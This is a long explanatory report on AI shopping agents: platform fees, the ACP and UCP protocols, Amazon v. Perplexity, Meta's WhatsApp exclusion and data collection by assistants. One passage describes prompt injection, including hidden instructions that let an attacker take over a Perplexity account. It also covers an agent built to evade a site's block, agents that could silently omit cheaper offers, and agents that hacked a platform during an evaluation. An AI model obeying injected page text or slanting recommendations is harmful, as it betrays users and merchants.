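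Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival app stores inside Google Play and to give them access to the Play catalog, except for apps whose developers opt out. This addresses a problem that links don't, because a new store needs apps to attract users and users to attract developers, the same loop that once protected Windows. Google and Epic tried to replace the order with a settlement, but Nancy Rose, an economist at MIT, told the court that the settlement was unlikely to help rivals overcome that disadvantage in time. The companies withdrew the settlement in July 2026.

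Donato's injunction lasts three years, and he wants monthly reports on it, according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*. In August he gave Google a week to remove extra taps and warning screens that got in the way of installing rival stores (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*). It is too early to know whether users will want those stores. The blogger John Gruber, whom Tsai also quotes, expects the big app developers to opt out, except possibly for games.

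The European Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion in March 2024 for keeping music services from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. In April 2025 it fined Apple another €500 million under the DMA, which requires gatekeepers to let developers promote outside offers without paying a fee. Apple appealed.

Apple's replacement fees in Europe were more complicated than the 27% in the US. Under terms it introduced in 2024, developers who wanted to use other app stores had to pay €0.50 for each user's first installation in a year, with the first million installations exempt. The developer of a free app with two million such installations would have owed €500,000 even if it sold nothing. In June 2025 Apple announced different charges for apps that sent users elsewhere to pay: 2% for bringing in a new customer, 5% or 13% for the store's services, and 5% for its technology, for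 a total of up to 20%. Each charge has its own justification, which makes the total harder for a regulator to attack than a single commission.

### The same controls inside an assistant

AI providers have begun to use parts of the app-store model. OpenAI reviews outside apps before it lists them in ChatGPT's directory. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from certain shops without leaving the conversation. OpenAI charged the merchant a fee on each completed purchase but did not publish the rate.

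OpenAI promised that products with Instant Checkout would get no preference in its results. But it also said that when several shops sold the same product, it ranked them by factors including price, quality, stock and whether they offered Instant Checkout. Including Instant Checkout is reasonable because buying with one tap is convenient. It also means that a shop that declines to pay the fee may appear below an otherwise identical shop that pays it.

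An agent provider has less need for an anti-steering rule than Apple had. Apple couldn't write Spotify's app, so it had to forbid Spotify from mentioning lower prices. An agent provider controls the agent's answer and can leave out that a hotel's own website is €10 cheaper. Epic could show a judge Apple's written rule, but an omission from one user's answer is much harder to detect and may be an ordinary mistake.

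Advertising is another way to charge for the same attention. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in January 2026 and said that they would not influence its answers. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, Perplexity ended its own tests early in the year for fear of losing users' trust, and Anthropic said in February that it intended to keep Claude free of ads. A payment that changes which product the agent recommends is a bigger problem than a labeled box under an answer, which resembles a search ad, because the user has asked for advice and may never see the alternatives.

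### Joining OpenAI's protocol or Google's

Agentic commerce is shopping in which an agent finds, chooses or buys the product. To order from many shops, an agent needs a standard way to look up products, fill a basket and pay. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) for this purpose, and Google developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with a group of retailers and payment firms.

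| | ACP | UCP |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| Initial backers | OpenAI and Stripe | Google, with Shopify, Walmart, Carrefour, Visa, Stripe and others |
| How a merchant joins | Applies to the program, sends in its catalog regularly, and builds connections for orders and payment | Publishes a file on its own website that lists its services and accepted payment methods |
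| Who steers it | OpenAI and Stripe | A technical council that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe have joined |
| License | Open source | Open source |

A merchant has to apply to join ACP, much as a developer submits an app to Apple, but can announce itself under UCP without asking anyone. According to PPC Land, an advertising trade news site, UCP also has broader governance, with several of Google's competitors on its council. That makes it harder for Google to change the standard in its own favor.

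But an open protocol doesn't guarantee a merchant any customers. Anyone may copy ACP's code, but OpenAI still decides which shops appear in ChatGPT. Publishing a UCP file makes a shop readable to Gemini, but Google still decides whether Gemini recommends it. The French authority wants these standards set transparently and collaboratively so that no dominant company controls them. This would help with compatibility and technical access but do little about ranking, which happens inside each company's product.

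Neither protocol had much visible use in the first half of 2026. In May, Originality.ai scanned more than three million public websites and found the UCP file on 26 of them. The scan came only four months after UCP's launch and would have missed merchants still testing in private, but 26 is very few for a standard with such large backers. The best-known result for ACP is from Walmart, where early checkout inside ChatGPT reportedly converted at a third of the rate of ordinary links to its website. PPC Land reported both figures.

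Merchants also need to make their pages readable to agents. The Autorité cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of web pages in France would let an agent recommend a product reliably, because most pages lack structured data, customer reviews or photographs that software can read. The estimate may be pessimistic, since it comes from Mirakl, which was launching a product to solve this problem.

### What a commission does to one sale

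Suppose a shop sells a coffee machine for $80. The machine, delivery and card processing cost the shop $68, which leaves a profit of $12. If an agent provider takes an illustrative 5% commission, it receives $4, a third of that profit. At 15%, half of Apple's standard rate, the shop would make no profit.

The shop may still be happy to pay the $4. If it normally spends $6 on search ads to win each sale, the agent is cheaper and charges only when someone buys. But if the customer already knew the shop and would have gone to its website anyway, the shop gets nothing for its $4.

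This gives a rough limit on what a provider can charge:

highest commission = m × (1 − r)

Here m is the shop's profit on the sale before the commission, and r is the fraction of the agent's customers who would buy from the shop directly if it left the agent. If half of them would, the shop with the coffee machine can pay up to $6, or 7.5% of the price. If 90% would, the shop should leave as soon as the commission exceeds $1.20, or 1.5%. The formula ignores what the shop saves on advertising, and including those savings would raise the limit.

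For a $10 costume in a game, the seller's margin m is close to $10 because another copy costs almost nothing to supply. If half the buyers would find another way to pay, the developer would tolerate a commission of up to $5. On the iPhone, the share of such buyers, r, was low for many games because Apple had blocked the alternatives. Apple could therefore sustain a 30% commission on digital goods, but the same rate would have driven away most sellers of physical goods. Agents are likely to face the same limit, so they could charge the most for software subscriptions, games and perhaps unsold hotel rooms, and much less for groceries or electronics.

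Walmart's experience shows that a modest commission can matter less to a merchant than lost sales. Suppose 1,000 people ask an agent about the coffee machine. If the agent sends them to the shop's website and 30 buy, the shop earns $360. If they have to buy inside the conversation and only 10 do, the shop earns $80 after the 5% commission. Waiving the commission would raise this to only $120. At that conversion rate, the provider has to improve its checkout before it can expect merchants to pay for it.

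The Autorité cites the consulting firm EY's estimate that the average complex agent task costs $1.20 in 2026, compared with 4 cents for a single answer in 2023. If shopping tasks cost that much and one in ten led to a purchase, the provider would spend $12 for every $4 it received in commission. Simple purchases may well cost the provider less, but the gap suggests that small commissions on physical goods won't cover the cost of free agents, which will tempt providers to add advertising or raise their fees.

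### Which websites agents rely on

A shop's chances of being recommended depend heavily on which sites the agent consults before it answers. To investigate this, the Autorité put 550 questions to ChatGPT and Gemini between May 20 and 30, 2026. It generated the questions automatically and then checked them by hand. It used 350 opening questions about electronics, household appliances, transport and hotels, and 200 follow-up questions requesting specific offers and prices for electronics and appliances from French retailers. The investigators turned on web search and recorded the sites that each service consulted. For ChatGPT, they could also see which of those sites the answer cited.

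ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit 306 times for the 350 opening questions and cited it twice, and consulted it 171 times for the follow-ups and never cited it. (The percentages in the published ChatGPT table use inconsistent totals, so the counts are more reliable.) A user who checked the links would therefore have had little idea that Reddit was part of the research. By contrast, ChatGPT cited the retailers Darty, Fnac and Boulanger in most of the cases where it had consulted them for a follow-up question.

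Gemini relied on different sites. For the opening questions, it consulted YouTube, which Google owns, most often (68 times, compared with 30 for ChatGPT). This is weak evidence of self-preferencing, since YouTube has many product reviews and Gemini rarely used it for the follow-ups. For those, it mainly consulted the price comparison site Idealo (174 times) and the retailer Cdiscount (125 times). Cdiscount wasn't among ChatGPT's ten most consulted sites at either stage.

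Some of the differences have mundane causes. ChatGPT often translated a French question into English before searching, which led it to more British and American publications. French sites can lose readers this way even if no one intended to disadvantage them. Neither service relied on just a handful of sources. The ten most consulted sites made up 24% of ChatGPT's consultations and 20% of Gemini's. The range varied by subject, with ChatGPT consulting 42 domains for 100 transport questions and 152 for 50 hotel questions.

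The Autorité warns that the results have no statistical significance and should not be treated as findings of fact. It used the programming interfaces of ChatGPT and Gemini, which may behave differently from the apps people use, and the Gemini website seemed to bring in more of Google's own services than the programming interface did. The Autorité also recorded sources without assessing whether the recommended products were good or whether money had influenced the choice. The test does show that a shop can be prominent in one assistant and nearly absent from another. As long as that remains true and people use several assistants, no single provider decides whether the shop gets seen.

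### Position, sponsorship and first offers

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tests whether ranking changes what an agent buys. The researchers built a mock online shop and sent AI models to buy products from it. To isolate the effect of ranking, they randomly varied each product's position, along with its price, rating, number of reviews and labels.

All the models favored products in the top row but differed in which column they preferred. They were less likely to buy a product marked as sponsored and more likely to buy one that the shop endorsed. They generally responded to prices and ratings in the direction expected of people, though some responded much more strongly than others. Small changes to a product's description, written by another AI model to appeal to the buyer, could also win substantial market share.

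The bias against sponsored products is a problem for marketplaces that sell ads, and it gives a company like Amazon a commercial reason to keep outside agents off its site. The finding is less reassuring about ads inside an agent, because in the experiment the shop attached the label and the agent had no stake in the sale. An agent's provider can write instructions for the model, train it differently, or choose which products it sees. The favorable response to endorsements also suggests that marketplaces could easily avoid the bias by selling endorsements instead of labeled ads.

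Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research studied offers in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. With good search results, the best models came close to the optimal outcome for customers. They did worse as the number of options grew, and all of them strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received. Responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than offering better quality did.

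If real agents behaved this way, a provider could decide many sales by choosing whose offer arrived first, without hiding the others. But both studies used simulated markets and models from 2025. Stronger models may already have smaller biases, and developers can train a model to wait for several offers or shuffle them before it decides. The experiments show that position can affect an agent's choice, but they don't measure how much it affects purchases made with the agents of late 2026.

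There is better evidence from real users about a related source of power, the ability to keep people from visiting other sites. In a randomized experiment with more than a thousand desktop Chrome users, published in April 2026, Google's AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8% when they appeared, PPC Land reports. The experiment covered search in general, and someone who wants to buy a coffee machine must eventually reach a seller. But if people read one answer instead of comparing several sites, a place in that answer becomes more valuable.

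### Will agents become toll collectors?

Colville predicts that agents will charge merchants heavy commissions. This can happen only if a large share of a merchant's customers come through an agent, few of them are willing to buy any other way, and the merchant can't turn to another agent. None of these conditions is yet true of shopping in general. In France, less than 5% of traffic to shopping sites comes from agents. A merchant that dislikes an agent's terms can give up that traffic without much harm.

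The share could grow to 20–25% by 2030, according to *AI agents*, the Autorité de la concurrence's English summary of its opinion. This projection calls for caution because the market hardly exists yet and Walmart's conversion rate was poor. But poor conversion may be temporary. People were also slow to trust websites with their card numbers, and a checkout that remembers an address and a payment method should eventually be more convenient than one that doesn't.

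Promises to refuse advertising are weaker evidence against the prediction. Anthropic and Perplexity can change their policies, as Perplexity did when it dropped its ads, and a provider without ads can still charge commissions. The promises do have some value while users can switch providers, because a provider that sells its recommendations risks losing people who distrust sponsored answers to one that has promised not to run ads.

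A fee that seems low in a platform's early years can still become a problem later. Apple set its 30% commission when the App Store opened in 2008 with about 500 apps, and many developers thought it a good deal compared with selling software in boxes. The rate hardly changed, but it became a burden once the iPhone was indispensable and developers had no other way to reach its users.

For physical goods, thin margins and easy access to merchants' own websites should keep commissions low for some time. Higher commissions are more plausible for digital goods and for products that many shops sell at the same price. In those markets, a small advantage in ranking can decide who makes the sale, and a shop may pay a fee mainly because its competitor does. OpenAI considers whether such shops offer Instant Checkout when it ranks them, and that precedent is therefore more important than the size of its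 first fee.

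## Whether other companies must let an agent in

A shop that dislikes an agent's terms, or fears losing its customers to the agent's provider, can try to keep the agent out. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the assistant in its Comet browser, but a US appeals court declined to treat the assistant as an intruder on Amazon's site. Meta changed its terms to exclude rival assistants from WhatsApp, and the European Commission ordered it to preserve their access. Neither decision gives agents a general right to enter other companies' services.

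### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet has three parts, according to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed in support of Perplexity together with Mozilla and others. An ordinary browser runs on the user's computer, and the assistant works inside it. The AI models that direct the assistant run on Perplexity's servers. If a user asks for a coffee machine from Amazon, this happens:

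1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's model chooses the next step, such as opening a product page, and the servers send that instruction back to the user's computer.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

The cycle repeats until the task is done. According to this description, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and the user's password stays on the device. After the user logs in, Amazon gives the browser a cookie, a string of characters that the browser sends back with each request to identify the user's account. The browser sends the same cookie whether the user or the assistant clicks, so the assistant's requests look like those of a logged-in customer.

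### Why the assistant didn't identify itself

The two companies had clashed before Comet. In November 2024 Perplexity offered a "Buy with Pro" feature that ordered from Amazon through a few accounts Perplexity ran, which could make it hard for buyers to return goods. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) says Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the companies had settled on terms.

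In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's assistant in its store and asked Perplexity to identify it, as Amazon's conditions of use require. By Amazon's account, Perplexity refused, Amazon put up a technical block, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it.

Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string. Perplexity's Comet browser sent the same string as Google's Chrome. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognize and block its assistant.

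A browser may also imitate Chrome for an innocent reason, which is that some websites turn off features for browsers they don't recognize. Vivaldi and Brave, which are built on the same code as Chrome, often imitate it for this reason. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, adds that Chrome's user-agent string includes the names "Mozilla" and "Safari" for similar reasons.

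This could explain why Perplexity launched Comet with Chrome's string, but it doesn't explain why Perplexity refused Amazon's request or worked around the block. Perplexity could have kept the string for people browsing by hand and added a separate signal whenever the assistant took over. It probably expected Amazon to use that signal to block the assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. The complaint described a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025), while Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Amazon's claimed losses included the cost of tracing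 Comet and building defenses against it.

### The injunction and its reversal

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained, according to Mondaq. The Ninth Circuit paused the order the following week, before it took effect.

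Chesney had relied on a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures collected people's data from several social networks with their permission, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that this broke the CFAA because the users' permission couldn't override Facebook's refusal. Chesney applied the same reasoning to Amazon's customers and Comet.

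At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he added, according to Stockopedia.

The three-judge panel chose a different analogy on August 4 and lifted the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under either statute, because the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the panel took "access" to mean entering a computer. Perplexity's servers had no direct contact with Amazon's, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions didn't amount to entry. The assistant couldn't count as the intruder either, because the CFAA applies to a person who gains access and the assistant is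 a tool.

The court distinguished Power Ventures because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. It also resolved ambiguities in the CFAA against liability, as courts do with criminal statutes. Violations can lead to prison, and Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary Comet users to prosecution.

Amazon argued that the assistant might miss the best price or product, but the judges found this evidence of harm weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The ruling was a prediction about the case based on limited evidence, and the main lawsuit continues. The judges also wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

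Amazon asked a larger panel of 11 judges to rehear the case. It argued that when a user says only "order paper towels" and Perplexity's system picks Amazon, uses the stored login and clicks through to the order, the user has not chosen to visit Amazon's store (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court denied the request on September 10 (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

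The paper towel order is a good example because it is vague enough to leave the choice of shop to Perplexity. The August ruling rested mainly on which computers exchanged data. But the judges left open whether a company could be liable under the CFAA if its agent had more autonomy, or if the company controlled the agent more closely, and they didn't say how much of either would be enough.

Amazon had proposed a simpler test that also depended on a technical detail. Its lawyer told the judges that the assistant stops working when disconnected from Perplexity, so Perplexity must be the one acting. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer. The assistant would then work without the connection, and Amazon would probably object just as much.

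The ruling may offer less protection to newer agents. OpenAI's Dots agents work on cloud computers that OpenAI provides, so their requests to a shop don't have to go through the user's device. Cooley warns that agents built this way carry more legal risk. A cloud agent that follows an exact instruction could therefore face more risk under the CFAA than a Comet assistant that chooses the shop itself. Providers could reduce the risk by running agents on users' devices, but they would then depend more on the operating system's owner.

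### What Amazon can still do

Nothing in the ruling requires Amazon to serve Comet's assistant, and Amazon soon blocked another agent. On September 20, people who had sent Meta's Muse to shop on Amazon began seeing a message that an unauthorized agent was violating the conditions they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon evidently recognized Muse without Meta's help, at least for a time.

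Blocks like this can turn into a contest, as happened with Comet's update in 2025. Amazon also asks some automated visitors to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Modern Retail (2025) reported that in November 2025 Amazon added two OpenAI crawlers, including the one that looks up live information for ChatGPT users. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the file is not legally binding. It keeps out only crawlers that identify themselves and comply, which puts them at a disadvantage to those that don't.

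Contract law may be more useful to Amazon than the CFAA. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what that means for Perplexity's users, who might now face claims themselves. Amazon could close their accounts or even sue them, but that would punish its own paying customers.

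To hold Perplexity liable for breach of contract, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself had accepted the terms, perhaps when it ran its own Amazon accounts in 2024. Amazon could also argue that Perplexity wrongly led customers to break their agreements with Amazon. The court left such claims open, along with claims for trespass on Amazon's equipment and for bypassing digital locks.

Such claims mattered in an earlier dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA, but the trial court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction. Perplexity's position differs because its customers hold the accounts, but a win under the CFAA doesn't settle whether it can keep sending its assistant to Amazon.

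Amazon filed a new version of its complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. If Amazon can prove that the court misunderstood how Comet works, it may be able to reopen the CFAA question too, because the August ruling depended on those technical details.

### Reasons to refuse an agent

Security is Amazon's best reason for wanting to know when an agent is shopping. An AI model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream, so it can treat text on the page as instructions. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in the page, which is called prompt injection. A seller might, for example, hide text in a photograph telling the agent to choose its product. The browser maker Brave demonstrated a more serious attack on Comet. When a user asked for a summary of a Reddit page,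 hidden instructions on the page let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and steal email.

On Amazon, such an attack could produce fraudulent orders or fake reviews. Educated Guesswork accepts the danger but notes that a serious flaw in an ordinary browser could do the same damage, and that Amazon's customers already face simpler kinds of card fraud. The Ninth Circuit found little evidence that Comet's assistant would create security risks for Amazon. Bristows' *Agentic AI* asks whether the judges would have reasoned differently if they had heard the case after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That break-in came from a cybersecurity evaluation, so it is better evidence of what capable agents can do than of the risks of a shopping assistant.

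These risks are a better reason for extra checks than for a complete ban. If Amazon knew an agent was placing an order, it could ask the customer to confirm an unusual purchase or a new delivery address. It can also search product listings for hidden instructions, which an agent's provider can't remove from Amazon's site.

Server load is a weaker reason to block Comet, since its assistant uses an ordinary browser. An agent that compared hundreds of products for every purchase would load far more pages than a person, but a site can limit the number of requests without banning agents.

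The dispute is also about money, though Kaba's letter never mentions advertising. The letter describes a carefully designed store in which an agent may overlook useful information or fail to offer to add an item to an existing delivery. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon really wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). According to EFF, Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covered only products sold on Amazon and didn't compare other shops.

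Amazon could have both motives. Customers whose agent buys the wrong item may well blame Amazon, and Amazon also earns more when people look at sponsored products, which AI models tended to avoid in the mock-shop experiment.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison suits "Buy with Pro" better than Comet. A delivery app stands between the restaurant and the customer, as Perplexity did when it placed "Buy with Pro" orders through its own accounts. With Comet, customers order through their own Amazon accounts, so Amazon still knows who the buyer is. It mainly loses control over what the buyer sees before ordering.

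Users' advocates think that control belongs to the user, who can give it away. Browsers have always been able to block ads, translate pages or read them aloud without the site owner's approval. EFF warned that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would let sites forbid password managers and screen readers for blind people. That reading would also have threatened researchers who use automated tools to study websites. ProPublica's journalists used such tools to find that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, raised similar concerns about journalism in its *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026).

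EFF also cites an estimate that obstacles to comparing airfares cost consumers $7.3 billion a year. The figure is about airlines, but it illustrates why a seller might want to block comparison tools. An agent that can't check Amazon is much less useful for finding a good price.

The hardest disagreement is over whether agents should have to identify themselves. Sites must recognize an agent to apply special safeguards to it, which is a good reason to require identification, but they can also use that recognition to exclude the agent for commercial reasons. A duty to identify would therefore work best with some limit on refusals, at least for sites that agents and their users can't easily avoid. Without that limit, providers have a reason to hide their agents, which makes the security problem worse.

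### Meta closes WhatsApp to rival assistants

WhatsApp has an interface that businesses use to exchange messages with customers. An AI provider could use it to offer an assistant as a contact in the app. Every message between the user and the assistant went through Meta's servers, so Meta could stop the service completely. The provider had no equivalent of the Comet browser to get around a block.

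In October 2025, Meta announced new terms for the WhatsApp interface that excluded providers whose main product was a general-purpose AI assistant. From January 15, 2026, the terms also applied to assistants already on WhatsApp. A hotel could still use AI to answer guests' questions, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT through the interface. Meta's own assistant remained available in the app.

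Meta said that AI chatbots strained systems it had designed for other purposes. Load is a more plausible concern here than on Amazon's site, since people can have long conversations with an assistant and Meta's servers have to carry every message. But Meta could have limited the volume of messages or charged for the cost of carrying them. Its rule instead depends on what kind of company sends the messages, which fits the explanation poorly.

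Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in December 2025, shortly before they would have applied to existing assistants. Meta later offered rivals access for a fee on their messages. At an illustrative 5 cents a reply, someone who received 20 replies a day would cost the provider €30 a month. A provider with a free assistant would struggle to recover that, while Meta would owe no such fee to another company for its own assistant. As with Apple's 27% charge on purchases through links, a company can formally open its platform and still set a price that few rivals would pay.

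On June 9, 2026, the European Commission imposed its interim measures to preserve rivals' access. Under the EU's Regulation 1/2003, it can do this in urgent cases if it preliminarily finds that a company has broken competition law and sees a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. It has rarely used this power. The case for urgency was fairly strong, because people were still choosing their first assistants and might have settled on Meta's before a full investigation ended.

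It also mattered that Meta had opened the interface to other companies before excluding some of them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to support another company's app in Android Auto, its software for cars. The court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing access can be unlawful even if the excluded company could survive without it. The owner may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. The ruling makes it harder for Meta to defend excluding companies from WhatsApp's business interface than from a system it had built only for itself.

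### Why the two decisions don't add up to a right of access

The American and European decisions answer different questions.

| | Amazon v. Perplexity | Meta and WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Computer fraud statutes | EU competition law |
| Question | Does the agent's provider break into the site? | Does excluding rivals harm competition? |
| Decision | Amazon loses its temporary ban on the agent | Meta must preserve rivals' access for now |
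| Effect on blocking | Amazon may still block agents | The order limits Meta's power to exclude rival assistants |
| Still undecided | Contract and other claims, and the main lawsuit | Whether Meta broke the law |

Perplexity gained some protection against a lawsuit, but it can't demand that Amazon remove a block. It would probably need an antitrust case to get a US court to order that, and US courts generally let even a monopolist choose its business partners. Meta's rivals got something more valuable, a Commission order requiring Meta to keep access available. But that order covers one messaging service and depends on Meta's power over it.

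In the EU, a claim for access to Amazon's store would raise a different question from the WhatsApp case. The agent provider would have to show that Amazon held a dominant position and that shutting agents out harmed competition. Amazon could answer that it had never opened its checkout to outside agents. A small shop or single restaurant would rarely face such a claim, so in both places it can usually turn agents away for any commercial reason.

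## What an agent platform learns about its users

When a shop or mail service gives an agent access, the agent's provider may see whatever the user sees there. Search engines mainly collect what people type into them, but an agent has to read a person's mail to answer it. Critics of the large technology companies fear that a few dominant agents will monitor people more closely than search engines or social networks do, though some of the clearest evidence of excessive collection concerns small companies.

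### Moving one medical appointment

*Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) points out that an assistant may need to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply just to rearrange a meeting. ChatGPT can search mail, look up contacts and change calendar events in Apple's iCloud, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). Suppose a user types, "Move Thursday's cardiology appointment to an evening next week." Besides using the user's email and calendar, the agent opens the clinic's booking page and writes to the user's husband, who had planned to drive. The agent does this work on its provider's servers.

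| Data | In this example | Where it goes | Who can keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "Cardiology", "evening" | From the device to the agent's provider | Agent's provider |
| Mail | The clinic's confirmation, perhaps a referral letter | From the mail service to the agent's provider | Both |
| Calendar | The week's events and who will attend | From the calendar service to the agent's provider | Both |
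| Contacts | The husband's address | From the contacts service to the agent's provider | Both |
| Screen content | The booking page, perhaps with past visits | From the clinic's site to the agent's provider, as screenshots | Both |
| Tool results | Free slots and the new booking | From the clinic to the agent's provider | Both |
| Inferred facts | A possible heart problem, the user's working hours | Produced on the provider's servers | Agent's provider |
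| Stored memory | "Prefers evening appointments" | Saved on the provider's servers | Agent's provider |

Little of this stays on the user's device. ChatGPT's Mac app stores some data there, such as chat titles, but can start uploading a screenshot before the user sends the message, according to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*. Passwords and card numbers get more protection. OpenAI says the agent doesn't capture the password if the user takes over its browser to log in to the clinic. OpenAI's Dots agents can also pay with a substitute credential, which hides the card number from both the agent and the merchant (OpenAI, 2026).

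Other designs would send less data. A small model on the phone could read the calendar and send the clinic only a request for a free evening. A provider can also process data on a server without being able to read that data. Meta (2025) designed such a system, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp such as summaries of unread messages.

The inferred facts may be the most sensitive part of the record. A model can guess that a user has heart disease even if no email mentions it, and the guess may be wrong if the user is managing a parent's appointments. The provider also receives the address and evening plans of the user's husband, who may never have used the agent.

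A search engine's owner would learn much less. If the user looked up the clinic's phone number, the owner would get the search and the click. A browser can display the whole booking page without sending its maker a copy. An app store's owner knows whether the user installed the clinic's app, but normally not what the user does in it. An agent's provider can get all of this information, along with the mail that explains it.

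How much a company gains from connecting its agent to a user's accounts depends on what data it already has. Google already stores Gmail users' mail, so connecting Gemini mainly gives Google a new use for it. ChatGPT can also draw on Gmail if the user connects it, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported, and this gives a second company, OpenAI, access to the same mailbox.

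### What researchers found in the traffic

Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, tested the ten most popular AI search assistant extensions for Chrome. They used each one on 20 websites, half of them private, such as a university health portal, a mailbox and a bank. On each site they asked it for a summary and then a specific detail, and recorded what it sent out.

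Nine of the ten extensions relied on their developers' servers to produce answers, and several sent the full web page to those servers. Merlin, which had a million installations, also collected what the researchers typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the US tax agency's website, and passed users' questions to Google Analytics. Harpa's developer promised in its store listing not to collect or sell user data, but the extension collected student records and private messages. None of the extensions seemed to record ordinary browsing in the background, though some started automatically when the user searched Google.

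Two extensions were more careful. Wiseone asked for permission on each new website. Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address to Perplexity's server, which then fetched the page and couldn't see anything behind a login. That protects medical records, but it would also prevent an agent from rescheduling a medical appointment. An agent needs some of this data to do its job, which makes it harder to say how much collection is too much.

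The researchers also posed as a rich young man from Southern California who liked horses, and checked whether the assistants remembered these traits. After he had revealed them in searches, four assistants got all five right. But two of those four, Sider and Monica, also answered "yes" to the questions on age and interests in control runs, before he had revealed anything, so some of the apparent profiling was guesswork.

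*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) later tested the chatbots' own websites by typing "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots, and found that 17 shared information with at least one outside company. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable parts of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay a visit. Fifteen sent out the chat's web address or identifier. An identifier lets the recipient connect other information to the same chat, though it doesn't reveal what the user wrote.

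The sites also shared data for reasons other than advertising. Anthropic keeps ads out of Claude, but Claude's site put a keyword from the question into the page title, which then reached Intercom, the company that provides the site's customer-support window. Private chat modes substantially reduced tracking by outside companies. The researchers tested one prompt in a browser without tracking protection, so their results show what the sites send when nothing blocks them.

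Gemini, Meta AI and DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai contacted no outside companies. Gemini's site did send the page title to Google Analytics, but this didn't count as outside sharing because Google owns both. The same transfer from a start-up's site would have counted.

### Memories that users can't see or fully delete

Network traffic doesn't reveal what a provider remembers. To find out, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026) invented two people with personal details so unusual that an agent was unlikely to guess them. In June and July 2026, they ran about 3,800 sessions with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. They revealed the details in ordinary conversations and later tried to retrieve them with direct questions and trick prompts.

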